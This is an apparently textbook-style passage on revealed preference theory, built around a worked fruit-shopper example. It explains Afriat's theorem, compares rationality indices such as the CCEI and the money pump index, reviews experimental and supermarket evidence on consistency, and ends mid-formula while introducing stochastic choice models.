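Afriat's theorem is a representation theorem for a finite set of purchases. One direction is easy, because a chain of revealed preferences that led back to a strictly better bundle would require some bundle to have a higher utility than itself. For the other direction, Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from purchases that satisfy GARP. The construction needs two numbers for each purchase t: the utility u_t of the bundle, and a positive number λ_t, which is the extra utility that one more unit of money would have brought. These numbers must satisfy

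u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (the cost of bundle s at purchase t's prices − the amount spent at purchase t)

for every pair of purchases s and t. If bundle s would have cost 2 less than bundle t, for example, its utility must be lower by at least 2λ_t. As *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out, these inequalities are a finite linear system, so standard software can check whether they have a solution.

No such numbers exist for the fruit shopper. Monday's prices require u_Tuesday ≤ u_Monday − 2λ_Monday, and Tuesday's require u_Monday ≤ u_Tuesday − 2λ_Tuesday. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ_Monday + λ_Tuesday), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

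Now suppose she had bought the same bundles the other way round, with (2, 4) on Monday and (4, 2) on Tuesday. She would have spent 8 each day, and the other bundle would have cost 10. Setting both utilities to 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies the inequalities, since each one says only that 0 ≤ 2. Afriat's utility function then gives each bundle the lowest value of

u_t + λ_t × (the cost of the bundle at purchase t's prices − the amount spent at purchase t)

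over all the purchases. For a kilos of apples and b kilos of pears, this is the smaller of 2a + b − 8 and a + 2b − 8. Adding 8 changes nothing important, so we can use

V(a, b) = the smaller of 2a + b and a + 2b.

V fits the reversed purchases. On Monday she spends 2a + b, so she cannot get a utility above 8 with a budget of 8, and (2, 4) gives exactly 8. By the same reasoning, (4, 2) gives the maximum utility of 8 on Tuesday.

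Functions built this way are always continuous and concave. Concavity means that the utility of a weighted average of two bundles is at least the same weighted average of their utilities. So if a finite set of purchases fits some utility function that increases with every good, it also fits a continuous and concave one. No amount of such data can show that a person's utility function lacks these properties.

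### How far the purchases are from consistency

The CCEI scales every budget by the same fraction e, so Monday's purchase reveals a preference for (4, 2) over (2, 4) only if (2, 4) cost no more than 10e. If e is above 0.8, the two purchases still reveal strict preferences that contradict each other. At 0.8, each reduced budget is 8, exactly what the other bundle would have cost. The purchases then reveal only weak preferences, which are consistent if she is indifferent between the bundles. Her CCEI is therefore 0.8.

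With many purchases, a computer can find the CCEI by binary search. It tests GARP at e = 0.5, then at 0.75 if the purchases pass or 0.25 if they fail, and keeps halving the interval. Ten tests locate the CCEI to within 0.001. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) also gives a version of Afriat's inequalities for reduced budgets, which multiplies the amount spent by e. For the fruit shopper at e = 0.8, these inequalities have the same solution as before, with equal utilities and equal λs. So V, which fits the reversed purchases exactly, also fits her actual purchases once we reduce her budgets by a fifth.

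Varian's index allows a different fraction for each budget. The fruit shopper's contradiction disappears if Tuesday's budget is reduced to just under 80% and Monday's is left alone. Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, describe the index as the distance between the list of fractions and a list of ones. Here the distance from (0.8, 1) to (1, 1) is 0.2. (Reducing both budgets to 80% would give 0.28.) Dean and Martin describe another version, which makes the smallest fraction as large as possible. That version gives 0.8, the same as the CCEI, so a reported "Varian index" is hard to interpret unless the researcher says which version it is.

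The Houtman-Maks index counts purchases instead of money. Dean and Martin report it as the largest share of purchases that are consistent with one another. For the fruit shopper it is 1/2, because either purchase is consistent on its own. The index also works where it is unclear how to reduce a budget. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) uses it for surveys in which each respondent has an ideal answer and dislikes moving away from it in either direction. The CCEI reduces all budgets towards the point where the person has nothing, and these surveys have no such point.

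The money pump index measures how much a hypothetical trader could earn from the inconsistency. On Monday the trader buys (2, 4) in the market for 8 and sells the shopper (4, 2) for 10. On Tuesday he buys (4, 2) for 8 and sells her (2, 4) for 10. He has bought and sold the same fruit for a profit of 4. Echenique and colleagues divide this by the 20 she spent, which gives an index of 0.2. The trader would need to have (4, 2) in stock on Monday, since he doesn't buy it until Tuesday.

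Each cycle of purchases that violates GARP has its own money pump index, so Echenique and colleagues summarise a household by the mean or median index across its violations. These can be very hard to calculate because the 26 periods of data for each household allow about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles.

Dean and Martin's minimum cost index is the lowest total cost of ignoring enough revealed preferences to make the rest consistent, divided by total spending. The cost of ignoring a preference is the difference in price between the bundle the person bought and the one she passed up. For the fruit shopper, ignoring either preference costs 2 and removes the contradiction, so the index is 2/20 = 0.1. This is half the money pump index because the trader profits on both days, while removing the contradiction requires ignoring only one preference. The index is called HM-e in the 2011 paper, but the minimum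 cost index in later work, including that of Chen and colleagues.

### Errors in trade-offs

The indices so far measure money or count purchases. De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Relaxed Optimization*, measure errors in how a person trades one good for another. On Monday a kilo of apples costs as much as 2 kilos of pears. If a shopper who buys both is maximising her utility, one more kilo of apples must be worth exactly 2 kilos of pears to her. Otherwise she could do better by buying more of one and less of the other. Economists call this a first-order condition. Their index is the smallest ε for which, under some utility function, the rate at which she would trade one good for another, divided by their relative price, is between 1 − ε and 1/(1 − ε) at every purchase. De Clippel and Rozen consider only utility functions for which a mixture of two equally good bundles is better than either.

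The fruit shopper's contradiction disappears if she got the trade-off wrong on one of the days. (4, 2) has 2 more kilos of apples than (2, 4) and 2 fewer kilos of pears. If a kilo of apples was worth slightly less to her than a kilo of pears on Monday, then choosing (4, 2) no longer shows that she prefers it to (2, 4). But the market rate was 2 kilos of pears per kilo of apples, so her trade-off must have been wrong by a factor of about 2. This gives 1 − ε = 1/2, and the index is 0.5.

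For two conflicting purchases of two goods, the index is the smaller of two ratios, one for each purchase. Each ratio is the amount the person would have saved by buying the other bundle, divided by the reduction in her spending on the good she would have bought less of. On Monday the fruit shopper would have saved 2 by spending 4 less on apples and 2 more on pears, so the ratio is 2/4 = 0.5. Tuesday's ratio is the same, so the index is 0.5. With more than two purchases, the index is the largest value for any pair.

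The formula also shows that, for two purchases, 1 − CCEI can never exceed de Clippel and Rozen's index. In that case, 1 − CCEI is the smaller of the two savings as a fraction of the whole budget, which in this example is 2/10 = 0.2. The index divides the same savings by the cut in spending on one good, which can't be more than the whole budget. De Clippel and Rozen prove that the inequality holds for any number of goods and purchases. Small errors in trade-offs therefore guarantee a CCEI close to 1, but the errors can be large even when the CCEI is close to 1.

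The index does not depend on whether we measure fruit in kilos or pounds. It also applies when prices are not constant, as with a progressive income tax, where it is unclear how to reduce a budget. It has its own money pump interpretation. If the shopper believed on Monday that apples and pears were worth the same, a trader could buy a kilo of apples from her for 1, exchange it in the market for 2 kilos of pears, and sell her those for 2. He would multiply his money by 1/(1 − ε), which is 2 in this example.

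### Where the indices disagree

The fruit shopper's two purchases are mirror images, so some of the differences between the indices don't show up. Echenique gives a less symmetrical example, scaled up here to budgets of 10. When the two goods cost 0.5 and 1 per unit, the consumer buys 4 units of the first and 8 of the second. When they cost 1 and 0.5, she buys 10 units of the first and none of the second. The second bundle would have cost 5 at the first prices, and the first bundle would have cost 8 at the second prices.

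| Index | Value for consistent purchases | Fruit shopper | Echenique's consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Varian (distance) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Houtman-Maks | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Money pump | 0 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Minimum cost | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| First-order conditions | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

Four of the indices give the two people the same score. The money pump index scores Echenique's consumer as less consistent than the fruit shopper, because it adds the saving of 5 that she missed on the first occasion to the 2 she missed on the second. The CCEI, Varian's index and the minimum cost index depend only on the smaller saving, because breaking the cycle there takes the smallest adjustment. De Clippel and Rozen's index scores her as more consistent than the fruit shopper. To save 2 on the second occasion, she would have had to spend 6 less on the first good, so a smaller error in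 her trade-offs is enough to explain the purchase.

The difference is greatest when one comparison in a cycle is a tie. Suppose the fruit shopper had spent 11 on Tuesday and bought (3, 4). That bundle would have cost 10 on Monday, exactly what she spent that day. Her Monday bundle, (4, 2), would have cost 3 less on Tuesday than the one she bought. These purchases violate GARP. But if we reduce Monday's budget by any amount, she can no longer afford (3, 4) and the contradiction disappears, so the CCEI is 1. Varian's index and the minimum cost index are 0 for the same reason. The money pump index is 3/21, or about 0.14. Echenique and colleagues construct three purchases with a CCEI of 1 from which a trader could extract nearly everything the consumer spends.

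*Revealed Rationality* recommends money pump indices to avoid this problem. However, a result by Paweł Dziewulski offers some defence of the CCEI. Dziewulski and colleagues report that whenever the strict revealed preferences contain no cycle, the purchases fit a utility function with a threshold below which the person does not notice differences. Someone who thinks ties are unreliable evidence could therefore accept the purchases as approximately consistent. But the theorem does not limit the size of the threshold, so it does not show that the mistake was small.

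In real data the indices agree more often. Dean and Martin calculated several of them for 977 households in Denver, and the rank correlation between any two was at least 0.80, with the lowest between the CCEI and the Houtman-Maks index. The minimum cost index, which combines features of both, had correlations of 0.91 with the CCEI and 0.84 with Houtman-Maks. De Clippel and Rozen compared their index with the CCEI for 1,182 Dutch adults who had each made 25 budget choices. The rank correlation was 0.85, but the two indices disagreed about who was more consistent for about 15% of all pairs of people. The choice of index is therefore unlikely to change the broad picture in a large sample, but it can easily change which of two people is judged more consistent.

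### What the CCEI means

Many applied papers say that a person with a CCEI of 0.8 wastes 20% of her income. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026), for instance, likens a 5% reduction in budgets to the consumer throwing that money away. The paper also cites Echenique's criticism of the index.

Echenique objects that spending is wasteful only if the person could have achieved the same thing for less, and it is unclear what the "same thing" is. No utility function is compatible with her choices, so it cannot simply be her utility, but it could be the bundles themselves. If the fruit shopper had bought (2, 4) on Monday and (4, 2) on Tuesday, she would have paid 16 instead of 20 for the same fruit, saving 20%, as the wasted-income interpretation predicts. But if Echenique's consumer had swapped her two purchases, she would have paid 13 instead of 20, saving 35%, although her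 CCEI is also 0.8.

Polisson and Quah reply that the index has a clear meaning in terms of what they call cost-rationalisation. A utility function cost-rationalises a person's purchases if, each time, she could not have reached the same utility for less money. When utility is continuous and more is always better, this is equivalent to the usual requirement that she could not have bought a better bundle with the money she spent. The CCEI measures how nearly her purchases meet this condition. If it is 0.8, then under some utility function she never overspent by materially more than 20% of what she paid, but under any well-behaved utility function she could at least once have reached the same utility for about 20% less.

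Under V, for example, both of the fruit shopper's bundles have a utility of 8, and she could have reached that utility on either day by spending 8. Under any other utility function, she overspent by at least about 20% on one of the two days.

Polisson and Quah's interpretation is particularly natural for supermarket data, where researchers see only part of a household's spending. A shopper has no fixed budget for groceries and can spend whatever she saves on other things. Even if we don't know how much she wanted to spend on groceries, we can reasonably expect her not to pay more than necessary for what she got.

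It also answers Echenique's example of exchanging the purchases. Polisson and Quah imagine a household that buys one unit each of two foods when both cost 1, and two units of each during a festival, when both cost 2. Exchanging the purchases would reduce its total spending from 10 to 8. But the household wants more food during the festival, which is not irrational. Its purchases satisfy GARP, and its CCEI is 1. A person may aim for different levels of utility on different occasions, so she did not necessarily waste money just because she could have bought the same bundles for less in a different order.

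Even so, a CCEI of 0.8 does not mean that someone wastes 20% of her income. Consider another utility function for the fruit shopper, the smaller of (2a + b − 10)/100 and a + 2b − 8. On Monday she spends 2a + b, so with a budget of 10 she cannot get a utility above 0. Her purchase of (4, 2) gives her exactly 0, so she did not overspend. On Tuesday she bought (2, 4), with a utility of −0.02, which she could have reached for 7.98. According to this function, she overspent by 2.02 in total, or about 10% of her spending. According to V, she overspent by 4, or 20%. We cannot tell from her choices which function is right. The CCEI limits how efficient her worst purchase can be under any utility function, but it does not determine how much she overspent on the others.

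Echenique accepts the cost-efficiency interpretation and recommends that applied researchers adopt its exact wording, so there is less disagreement about what a single score means than the papers' titles suggest. Polisson and Quah have shown that the CCEI has a precise economic meaning, and Echenique is right that "wasted income" does not describe it.

Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, propose measuring total waste as the largest sum a trader could extract by supplying all of a person's purchases in a different order. For the fruit shopper this is 4. They prove that this sum equals the least she could have overspent, across all well-behaved utility functions, if she aimed for a certain total utility over the whole period. This assumes that she does not mind when she gets it. Under that assumption, the festival household would count as wasting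 2 out of 10. A researcher has to decide whether the assumption is reasonable for the purchases in question before treating the total as waste.

The CCEI also has a psychological interpretation. Dziewulski and colleagues summarise a 2020 paper in which Dziewulski derives the index from a just-noticeable difference, the smallest difference between bundles that a person can detect. The derivation uses semiorders, like the preferences of the coffee drinker who could not taste a small difference in sugar. If the fruit shopper's utility function is V, she bought a bundle with a utility of 8 each day when she could have bought one with a utility of 10. For this interpretation to explain her choices, she would have to be unable to notice an improvement of a quarter. That is plausible for a CCEI of 0.98, but much less so for 0.8. A shopper who can detect every difference but changed her mind on Monday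 night would have the same score, so the index alone cannot show that inattention is the cause.

### Comparing people by their CCEI

Echenique's other criticism is that a person with less stable preferences can have a higher CCEI. He imagines a consumer who alternates between two sets of tastes. She spends nearly all her money on cheese and bread in the first period, and on knives and rope in the second. Cheese costs a third as much in the second period as in the first, and bread costs half as much. Knives cost a third as much in the first period as in the second, and rope costs half as much. If she divides her money evenly between the two goods each time, her bundle would have cost 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12 of her budget in the other period, and her CCEI is about 0.42. If she buys almost only bread and then almost only rope, each bundle would have cost about half her budget in the other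 period, and her CCEI is about 0.5.

Echenique measures instability by the straight-line distance between the shares of the budget a consumer spends on each good in the two periods. The distance is 1 for the even split and about 1.41 for bread and rope, so the less stable consumer has the higher score. This conclusion depends on his choice of distance, which he admits is arbitrary. Both consumers move nearly their whole budget to different goods, so they are equally unstable if we measure instability by the share of spending that moves.

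Alice and Bob, who both have a CCEI of 0.8, are a more convincing example. A small change would give Bob the higher CCEI, although he changes his tastes every period and Alice only once. In her one unusual period, both goods cost 1/2, and Alice spends 90% of her budget of 1 on the first good. Suppose she had spent all of it on that good and bought 2 units. Those units would have cost only 2/3 in the odd-numbered periods, when the first good cost 1/3, so her CCEI would be 0.67. She would still be more consistent than Bob as measured by the number of purchases a researcher must discard.

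Polisson and Quah's interpretation explains this result but doesn't remove the problem. Alice's worst purchase is less efficient than any of Bob's, which is what the CCEI measures. But the index doesn't support the conclusion that Bob is more rational or that his preferences are more stable. Nor does it support treating equal differences in the CCEI as equal differences in rationality, as a linear regression does. In the example with cheese and rope, the relation between the CCEI and Echenique's measure of instability is not linear, so a rise in the CCEI from 0.5 to 0.55 may reflect a very different change in preferences from a rise from 0.8 to 0.85.

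The choice of index also depends on what researchers can calculate. Calculating the Houtman-Maks and minimum cost indices is NP-hard in general, although Dean and Martin handle about 720 purchases at a time by converting the calculation into a well-studied covering problem. Calculating the CCEI takes only repeated tests of GARP, and researchers can adapt it to more restrictive models such as expected utility. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) uses the CCEI partly because there is no known exact method for calculating a rival index, based on distances between bundles, for expected utility. Echenique recommends reporting several indices and explaining the strengths and weaknesses of each.

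## What the budget scores show about people

A CCEI of 0.9 means little until we know what someone choosing at random would score on the same budgets. Random choices always satisfy GARP if the budget lines never cross, and they can satisfy it most of the time even if the lines do cross.

### How often random choices pass

The fruit shopper from the earlier example has 10 to spend each day. Apples cost 2 and pears 1 on Monday, and the prices swap on Tuesday. Her purchases conflict only if each day's bundle would have cost less than 10 on the other day. If she spends a share s of Monday's money on apples, the same bundle would cost 10 × (s/2 + 2(1 − s)) on Tuesday, because apples halve in price and pears double. This is below 10 only if s is more than 2/3. Likewise, her Tuesday bundle would have cost less than 10 on Monday only if she spends more than 2/3 of Tuesday's money on pears. If she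 picks a random point on each budget line, each condition has a one-in-three chance of being met, so her purchases conflict 1/9 of the time and satisfy GARP the other 89%.

Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987 that researchers measure the power of a test by simulating people who choose at random from the same budget lines as the participants, and counting the share who violate GARP. For the fruit budgets, the power is 1/9. The remaining 8/9, the share of possible choices that satisfy GARP, is called the area, a measure from a 1991 paper by Reinhard Selten. Predictive success is the share of real people who satisfy GARP minus the area. It is 1 if everyone passes a test that random choices never pass, and negative if people pass less often than random choices.

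Suppose 92 out of 100 shoppers satisfy GARP on the fruit budgets. Random choices would satisfy it 89% of the time, so predictive success is only 0.92 − 0.89 = 0.03. If 23 of the 100 satisfied GARP in an experiment where random choices always failed, predictive success would be 0.23. The second experiment would be much better evidence that people maximise something, even though most people failed it.

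Adding goods makes the test weaker. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give an example with two budgets in which 82% of possible choices satisfy GARP with two goods and 95% with three. They prove that for a fixed number of purchases, the share of possible choices that violate GARP shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows, provided relative prices keep varying and stay within fixed limits.

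To see why, suppose that ten kinds of fruit halve in price between Monday and Tuesday and ten other kinds double. Two purchases still conflict only if the shopper spends more than 2/3 of her money each day on the ten kinds that cost more that day than on the other. But random spending spreads over all twenty kinds, so the share that goes to any ten is usually close to half. It exceeds 2/3 only about 6% of the time, and the chance of a conflict falls from 11% to 0.4%.

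High power is not enough to make a score impressive. For the surveys in *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point*, none of the simulated random respondents were perfectly consistent, so the power was 1. On average, a utility function fitted about 15 of a real respondent's 19 answers. To judge whether 15 is a good score, we would need to know how many of a random respondent's answers typically fit. From the power, we know only that it is fewer than 19.

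### Consistency and wealth in the Netherlands

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, compared the choices of 1,182 Dutch adults with those of random choosers. De Clippel and Rozen later reanalysed the adults' choices. The participants came from the CentERpanel, an online survey designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant divided points between two accounts 25 times by clicking on a budget line on a graph. The computer drew the lines at random, with at least one end at 50 points or more and neither above 100. Each account had an even chance of paying out. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid the participant €0.25 for each point in the account that won.

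The average CCEI was 0.881, but scores varied widely, as Choi and colleagues show in their online appendix:

| CCEI | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Aged 16–34 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

About 23% of participants satisfied GARP exactly, and 45% had a CCEI above 0.95. The researchers simulated 25,000 people who chose at random, all of whom violated GARP, with an average CCEI of 0.659. Only about 5% of the simulated people scored above 0.925, compared with more than half of the real participants. Most people's choices were therefore much more consistent than random ones. On average, 22.4 of a participant's 25 choices fitted a single utility function.

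But people can score high while making bad choices. Someone who puts everything into the blue account every time has a CCEI of 1, even though the red account often offers more points with the same chance of paying out. To detect such mistakes, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice, with the two accounts swapped, and recalculated the index for the combined 50 choices. The average fell to 0.733.

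Younger, richer and more educated participants were more consistent on average. Choi and colleagues also tested whether consistency predicts how well people manage their money in everyday life. They related the CCEI of the household member most involved in the finances to the household's wealth, excluding pensions. Their main analysis covers 517 households and adjusts for income, education, occupation, age and family structure. An increase of one standard deviation in the CCEI was associated with 18% more wealth. Other versions of the analysis gave between 15% and 19%.

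The estimate is imprecise. Its p-value of 0.017 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3% to 33%. The estimate also depends somewhat on the index used. The appendix results imply about 16% more wealth per standard deviation with the Houtman-Maks index and about 12% with Varian's, though the Varian result is significant only at the 10% level.

This correlation could arise because consistent people differ in some other way that makes them richer, such as having earned more in the past. But when Choi and colleagues adjusted for household income in 2004 and 2006, the estimate fell only slightly. It also changed little when they adjusted for willingness to take risks, conscientiousness, or how likely people thought they were to live to 80. The results count against these alternative explanations, provided the survey measured these factors well.

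Traits that the survey measured badly or not at all could contribute to the correlation between the CCEI and wealth. The survey had little about people's financial expectations and no direct measure of patience, for which conscientiousness is only a rough substitute. Intelligence may also explain part of the correlation. Some participants had taken a three-question test of whether they check their first intuitions. Each extra correct answer went with about 12% more wealth, and adjusting for the test reduced the estimate for the CCEI somewhat, but three questions cannot capture all the relevant differences in ability. The causation may also run the other way, with the experience of managing wealth making people better at dividing points between accounts.

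### Supermarket purchases

Outside the laboratory, researchers have to deal with errors in the data as well as in the choices. Echenique and colleagues studied the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern city between 1991 and 1993, grouped into 26 four-week periods. They searched for GARP violations in chains of up to four purchases and found at least one in 396 households (80%). But the median household with violations had only two conflicting pairs of periods out of a possible 325. The violations were also small, with a money pump index that averaged about 6%, or roughly $13 of an average monthly food bill of $213.

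Errors in the recorded prices could produce violations this small. Echenique and colleagues used the prices on the shelves, but some shoppers had paid less by using coupons. For two periods, the trader's profit from the money pump is the sum over all goods of

(difference in true prices) × (difference in quantities) + (difference in price errors) × (difference in quantities).

If the household maximised its utility at the true prices, and an extra dollar was worth the same to it in both periods, the first part cannot exceed zero, so any profit must come from the errors. Echenique and colleagues calculated how large a profit the errors could plausibly produce, given that coupon discounts had a standard deviation of about 1.1 cents per unit. They could not reject rationality for any household at the 5% level. They could reject it for about 5% of the money pumps only by assuming errors a fifth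 as large.

This is weaker support for utility maximisation than it sounds. When a household maximises utility, the first part of the sum is usually negative and offsets some of the errors. The test treats that part as zero, so it overestimates how much profit the errors can explain. A test this lenient could also fail to reject rationality for a household with no stable preferences.

When Echenique and colleagues simulated random spending on the budgets of 494 households, only three or four of the simulated households violated GARP, whereas 396 of the real ones did. Predictive success is therefore about −0.8. Crawford and Tian's theorem suggests an explanation. The simulated households spread their money over hundreds of brands, which makes it very hard to violate GARP. Real households buy only a few brands in each period, so their purchases have more opportunity to conflict. The negative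 score therefore does not mean that real households are less rational than random choosers. Echenique and colleagues conclude that random spending is a poor benchmark because it can look almost perfectly rational.

### Treating random choice as the default

Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2025), in *Are Consumers (Approximately) Rational?*, avoid this problem by comparing each person with a shuffled version of herself. They also reverse the burden of proof. Echenique and colleagues assumed that households were rational unless the data showed otherwise. The new test assumes that a person chooses at random unless there is enough evidence that she approximately maximises a utility function. It works as follows:

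1. Calculate the CCEI of her actual purchases.
2. For each purchase, record the proportions in which she bought the goods, such as two kilos of apples for every kilo of pears.
3. Shuffle these proportions among her budgets, adjusting the quantities so that she always spends the same amount as before.
4. Calculate the CCEI of the shuffled purchases, and repeat for many shuffles.
5. Reject random choice at the 5% level if at most 5% of the shuffles have a CCEI at least as high as the actual one.

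If prices had no influence on what she bought, every order of the proportions was equally likely, so her actual CCEI should not stand out from the CCEIs the other orders would give. The chance of wrongly rejecting random choice is therefore at most 5%, however few purchases there are.

The fruit shopper bought apples and pears in the ratio 2:1 on Monday and 1:2 on Tuesday. Swapping the ratios, the only other possible order, would give her (2.5, 5) on Monday and (5, 2.5) on Tuesday, which satisfies GARP. Her actual CCEI of 0.8 is the lower of the two, so it is no evidence against random choice. Even if she had bought the fruit in the better order, the p-value would be 50%, because there are only two orders. Rejecting random choice at the 5% level requires at least four purchases, which have 24 possible orders.

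*Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example with nine purchases and a CCEI of 0.984. Of the 362,880 possible orders, 2.49% have a CCEI at least that high, so the test rejects random choice at the 5% level but not at 1%. With more purchases, the researchers use a random sample of 10,000 orders. In simulations with two goods and people whose CCEI was at least 0.95, the test rejected random choice at the 5% level 44% of the time with ten purchases and every time with twenty.

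The 2021 version applies the test to two data sets. The first is from an experiment in which 76 people made 50 choices about dividing money between themselves and one other person, and 65 people divided it between themselves and two others. The second covers the 494 households that Echenique and colleagues studied. The table shows the share of people or households for whom the test rejected random choice.

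| Significance level | Sharing with one person | Sharing with two people | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 94% | 40% |
| 5% | 82% | 92% | 30% |
| 1% | 72% | 83% | 10% |

If all the households had chosen at random, the test would have rejected random choice at the 5% level for at most about 5% of them. It rejected random choice for 30%, which shows that many households respond to prices roughly as utility maximisers would. For the other 70%, there is no convincing evidence either way. The average CCEI in this sample is 0.95, but high scores were easy to get on these budgets.

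Cherchye and colleagues found stronger evidence against random choice when they repeated the test for a stricter model, limited to utility functions in which each dollar left over for other things always adds the same amount of utility. Fewer purchases fit this model, and the median CCEI fell from 0.97 to 0.84. Yet the test rejected random choice for 24% of households at the 1% level, up from 10%, because shuffled purchases fit the stricter model even less well.

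The test can reject random choice even when no utility function closely approximates a person's purchases. It counts her as an approximate maximiser as long as her purchases follow some utility function to some degree, even if they are very inefficient. The test can also fail to reject random choice when she does have preferences. For example, someone who always takes one spoonful of sugar with each cup of tea, whatever the prices, has a sensible utility function, but shuffling her purchases changes nothing. Cherchye and colleagues exclude such preferences by assuming that more of any one good is always better.

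Random choice is also hard to rule out for some people in experiments. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) applies a similar test to choices between gambles. The test keeps the number of times each participant chose the left gamble but shuffles the rounds in which they chose it. It could not distinguish about a third of the participants from people who choose left or right at random.

### Cut-off scores

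Many researchers count people as rational if their CCEI is above a fixed cut-off. Echenique recounts that Varian suggested 0.95 for "sentimental reasons", since it resembles the numbers statisticians use for significance, and acknowledged that it had no real basis. Cherchye and colleagues report that others use 0.90 or 0.99. One 2007 experiment chose 0.90 because most random choices on its budgets scored lower, but that reason applies only to those budgets.

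The lowest possible score depends on how much prices vary. Suppose apples cost 1.05 and pears 1 on Monday, and the prices are reversed on Tuesday. A shopper who spends all her money on the more expensive fruit each day has a CCEI of 1/1.05, or about 0.952. That is the lowest possible score on these two budgets if the shopper spends the same amount each day, so everyone passes a cut-off of 0.95. At the fruit shopper's original prices of 2 and 1, the same behaviour gives a CCEI of 0.5.

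The number of choices also affects the CCEI. An extra choice can lower the score but never raise it, because it can create new conflicts but cannot remove old ones. *GARP-EFM* (2026) reports an average CCEI of 0.870 for 154 people who each made 50 budget choices, of whom 13% satisfied GARP. The average in the Dutch sample was almost the same, but those participants made only 25 choices each and might have scored lower with 50.

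Researchers can instead base the cut-off on simulated random choices from the same budgets, as *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences* (2021) does with the Houtman-Maks index. They must still decide how strict to be. In that experiment, between 51% and 77% of participants counted as utility maximisers, depending on the tolerance. The permutation test gives each person her own cut-off, but researchers still have to choose the significance level.

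These methods show whether a score is better than chance, but not whether the approximation is good enough to use. A fixed cut-off can make sense for judging that if it is based on the intended use. For example, an adviser who will accept inefficiency of up to 5% in any purchase has a reason to require a CCEI of at least 0.95, whatever random choosers would score.

### The same people in an experiment and a supermarket

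Choi and colleagues interpret the correlation with wealth as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions. If they are right, people who are consistent in an experiment should also tend to be consistent elsewhere. Chen and colleagues tested this by scoring 1,055 supermarket customers in southern China twice, once on their choices in an experiment and once on 24 months of their meat and vegetable purchases. The two scores were uncorrelated, whether the researchers used the CCEI, the Houtman-Maks index, the money pump index or the minimum cost index.

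Noise in the supermarket scores could partly explain why they do not agree with the scores from the experiment, but it does not seem to be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues found that choices in the supermarket tended to be more random than those in the experiment, and very noisy scores would be only weakly correlated with anything, even if consistency were a general ability. But when Chen and colleagues assumed more about the form of the utility function, the supermarket scores agreed better with one another across types of food and periods of time, and they still did not agree with the scores from the experiment.

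Consistency does carry over between similar tasks. In an experiment, another 302 customers made budget choices about risky payments, sharing money with others, and food. Their scores were moderately correlated across the three tasks, most strongly between risk and sharing. Chen and colleagues also calculated a rank correlation of 0.51 between choices about risk and choices about when to receive money, using data from an earlier experiment.

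The influences on consistency also differed between the two settings. In the experiment, consistency depended on participants' cognitive ability, practice over the rounds and use of simple rules. In the supermarket, it varied with the season, the time of day, discounts and the customer's shopping experience. Echenique and colleagues had found no seasonal effect in ice cream purchases. The CCEI from an experiment may therefore measure a skill that helps people with financial decisions, which would explain its correlation with wealth in the Netherlands. But it is a poor guide to whether a single utility function describes the same person's supermarket purchases.

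## Telling random error from inconsistent preference

Most of the measures so far treat each answer as the person's true preference. But people who face the same choice twice often choose differently. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) traces this observation to work by Mosteller and Nogee in 1951 and, in part, by Louis Thurstone in 1931. In an experiment reported in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007), 327 people chose between the same ten pairs of gambles twice. Between 7% and 22% of them changed their answer, depending on the pair, according to figures in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011).

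Random mistakes can produce cycles in the answers of someone whose preferences are consistent. Suppose someone always prefers A to B and B to C, but has an independent 12% chance of picking the wrong option in each comparison. She reports A over B, B over C and C over A if her only mistake is in the last comparison, which has a probability of 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.12, or 9.3%. She reports the opposite cycle if she gets the first two comparisons wrong and the last one right, which has a probability of 1.3%. Her answers therefore form a cycle about 11% of the time.

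To separate mistakes from preferences, researchers repeat each comparison many times and count how often the person picks each option. P(AB) is the probability that she picks A over B.

### Noise around one utility function

In Thurstone's 1927 model, every option has a fixed utility, but the person perceives it with a random error each time she chooses. The errors follow a normal distribution, and in the simplest version they are independent and have the same spread for every option. Birnbaum gives the example of gold coins that weigh 100 and 105 grams. Someone who lifts each coin once will judge the lighter one to be heavier about 20% of the time. Under the model, if she is also wrong about 20% of the time with coins of 105 and 110 grams, she should be wrong only about 5% of the time with coins of 100 and 110 grams.

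The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, gives each option a positive weight w and uses a simpler formula:

P(AB) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)).

The odds of picking A over B are then w(A) to w(B), so odds multiply along a chain. If the odds are 4 to 1 for both pairs of neighbouring coins, they are 16 to 1 for the heaviest against the lightest, and the person chooses wrongly between those two about 6% of the time. The utility of A is the logarithm of w(A), so the log odds of picking A over B are A's utility minus B's. A researcher can therefore treat log odds as reported strengths of preference and use cycle sums to find where someone's choices depart from the model.

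Both models imply strong stochastic transitivity: if P(AB) and P(BC) are at least 1/2, then P(AC) is at least as large as the larger of the two. The same is true for any noise that is independent and identically distributed across options. She picks A over B when the difference in utility outweighs the difference in errors, and the probability of this depends only on the utilities:

P(AB) = F(u(A) − u(B)),

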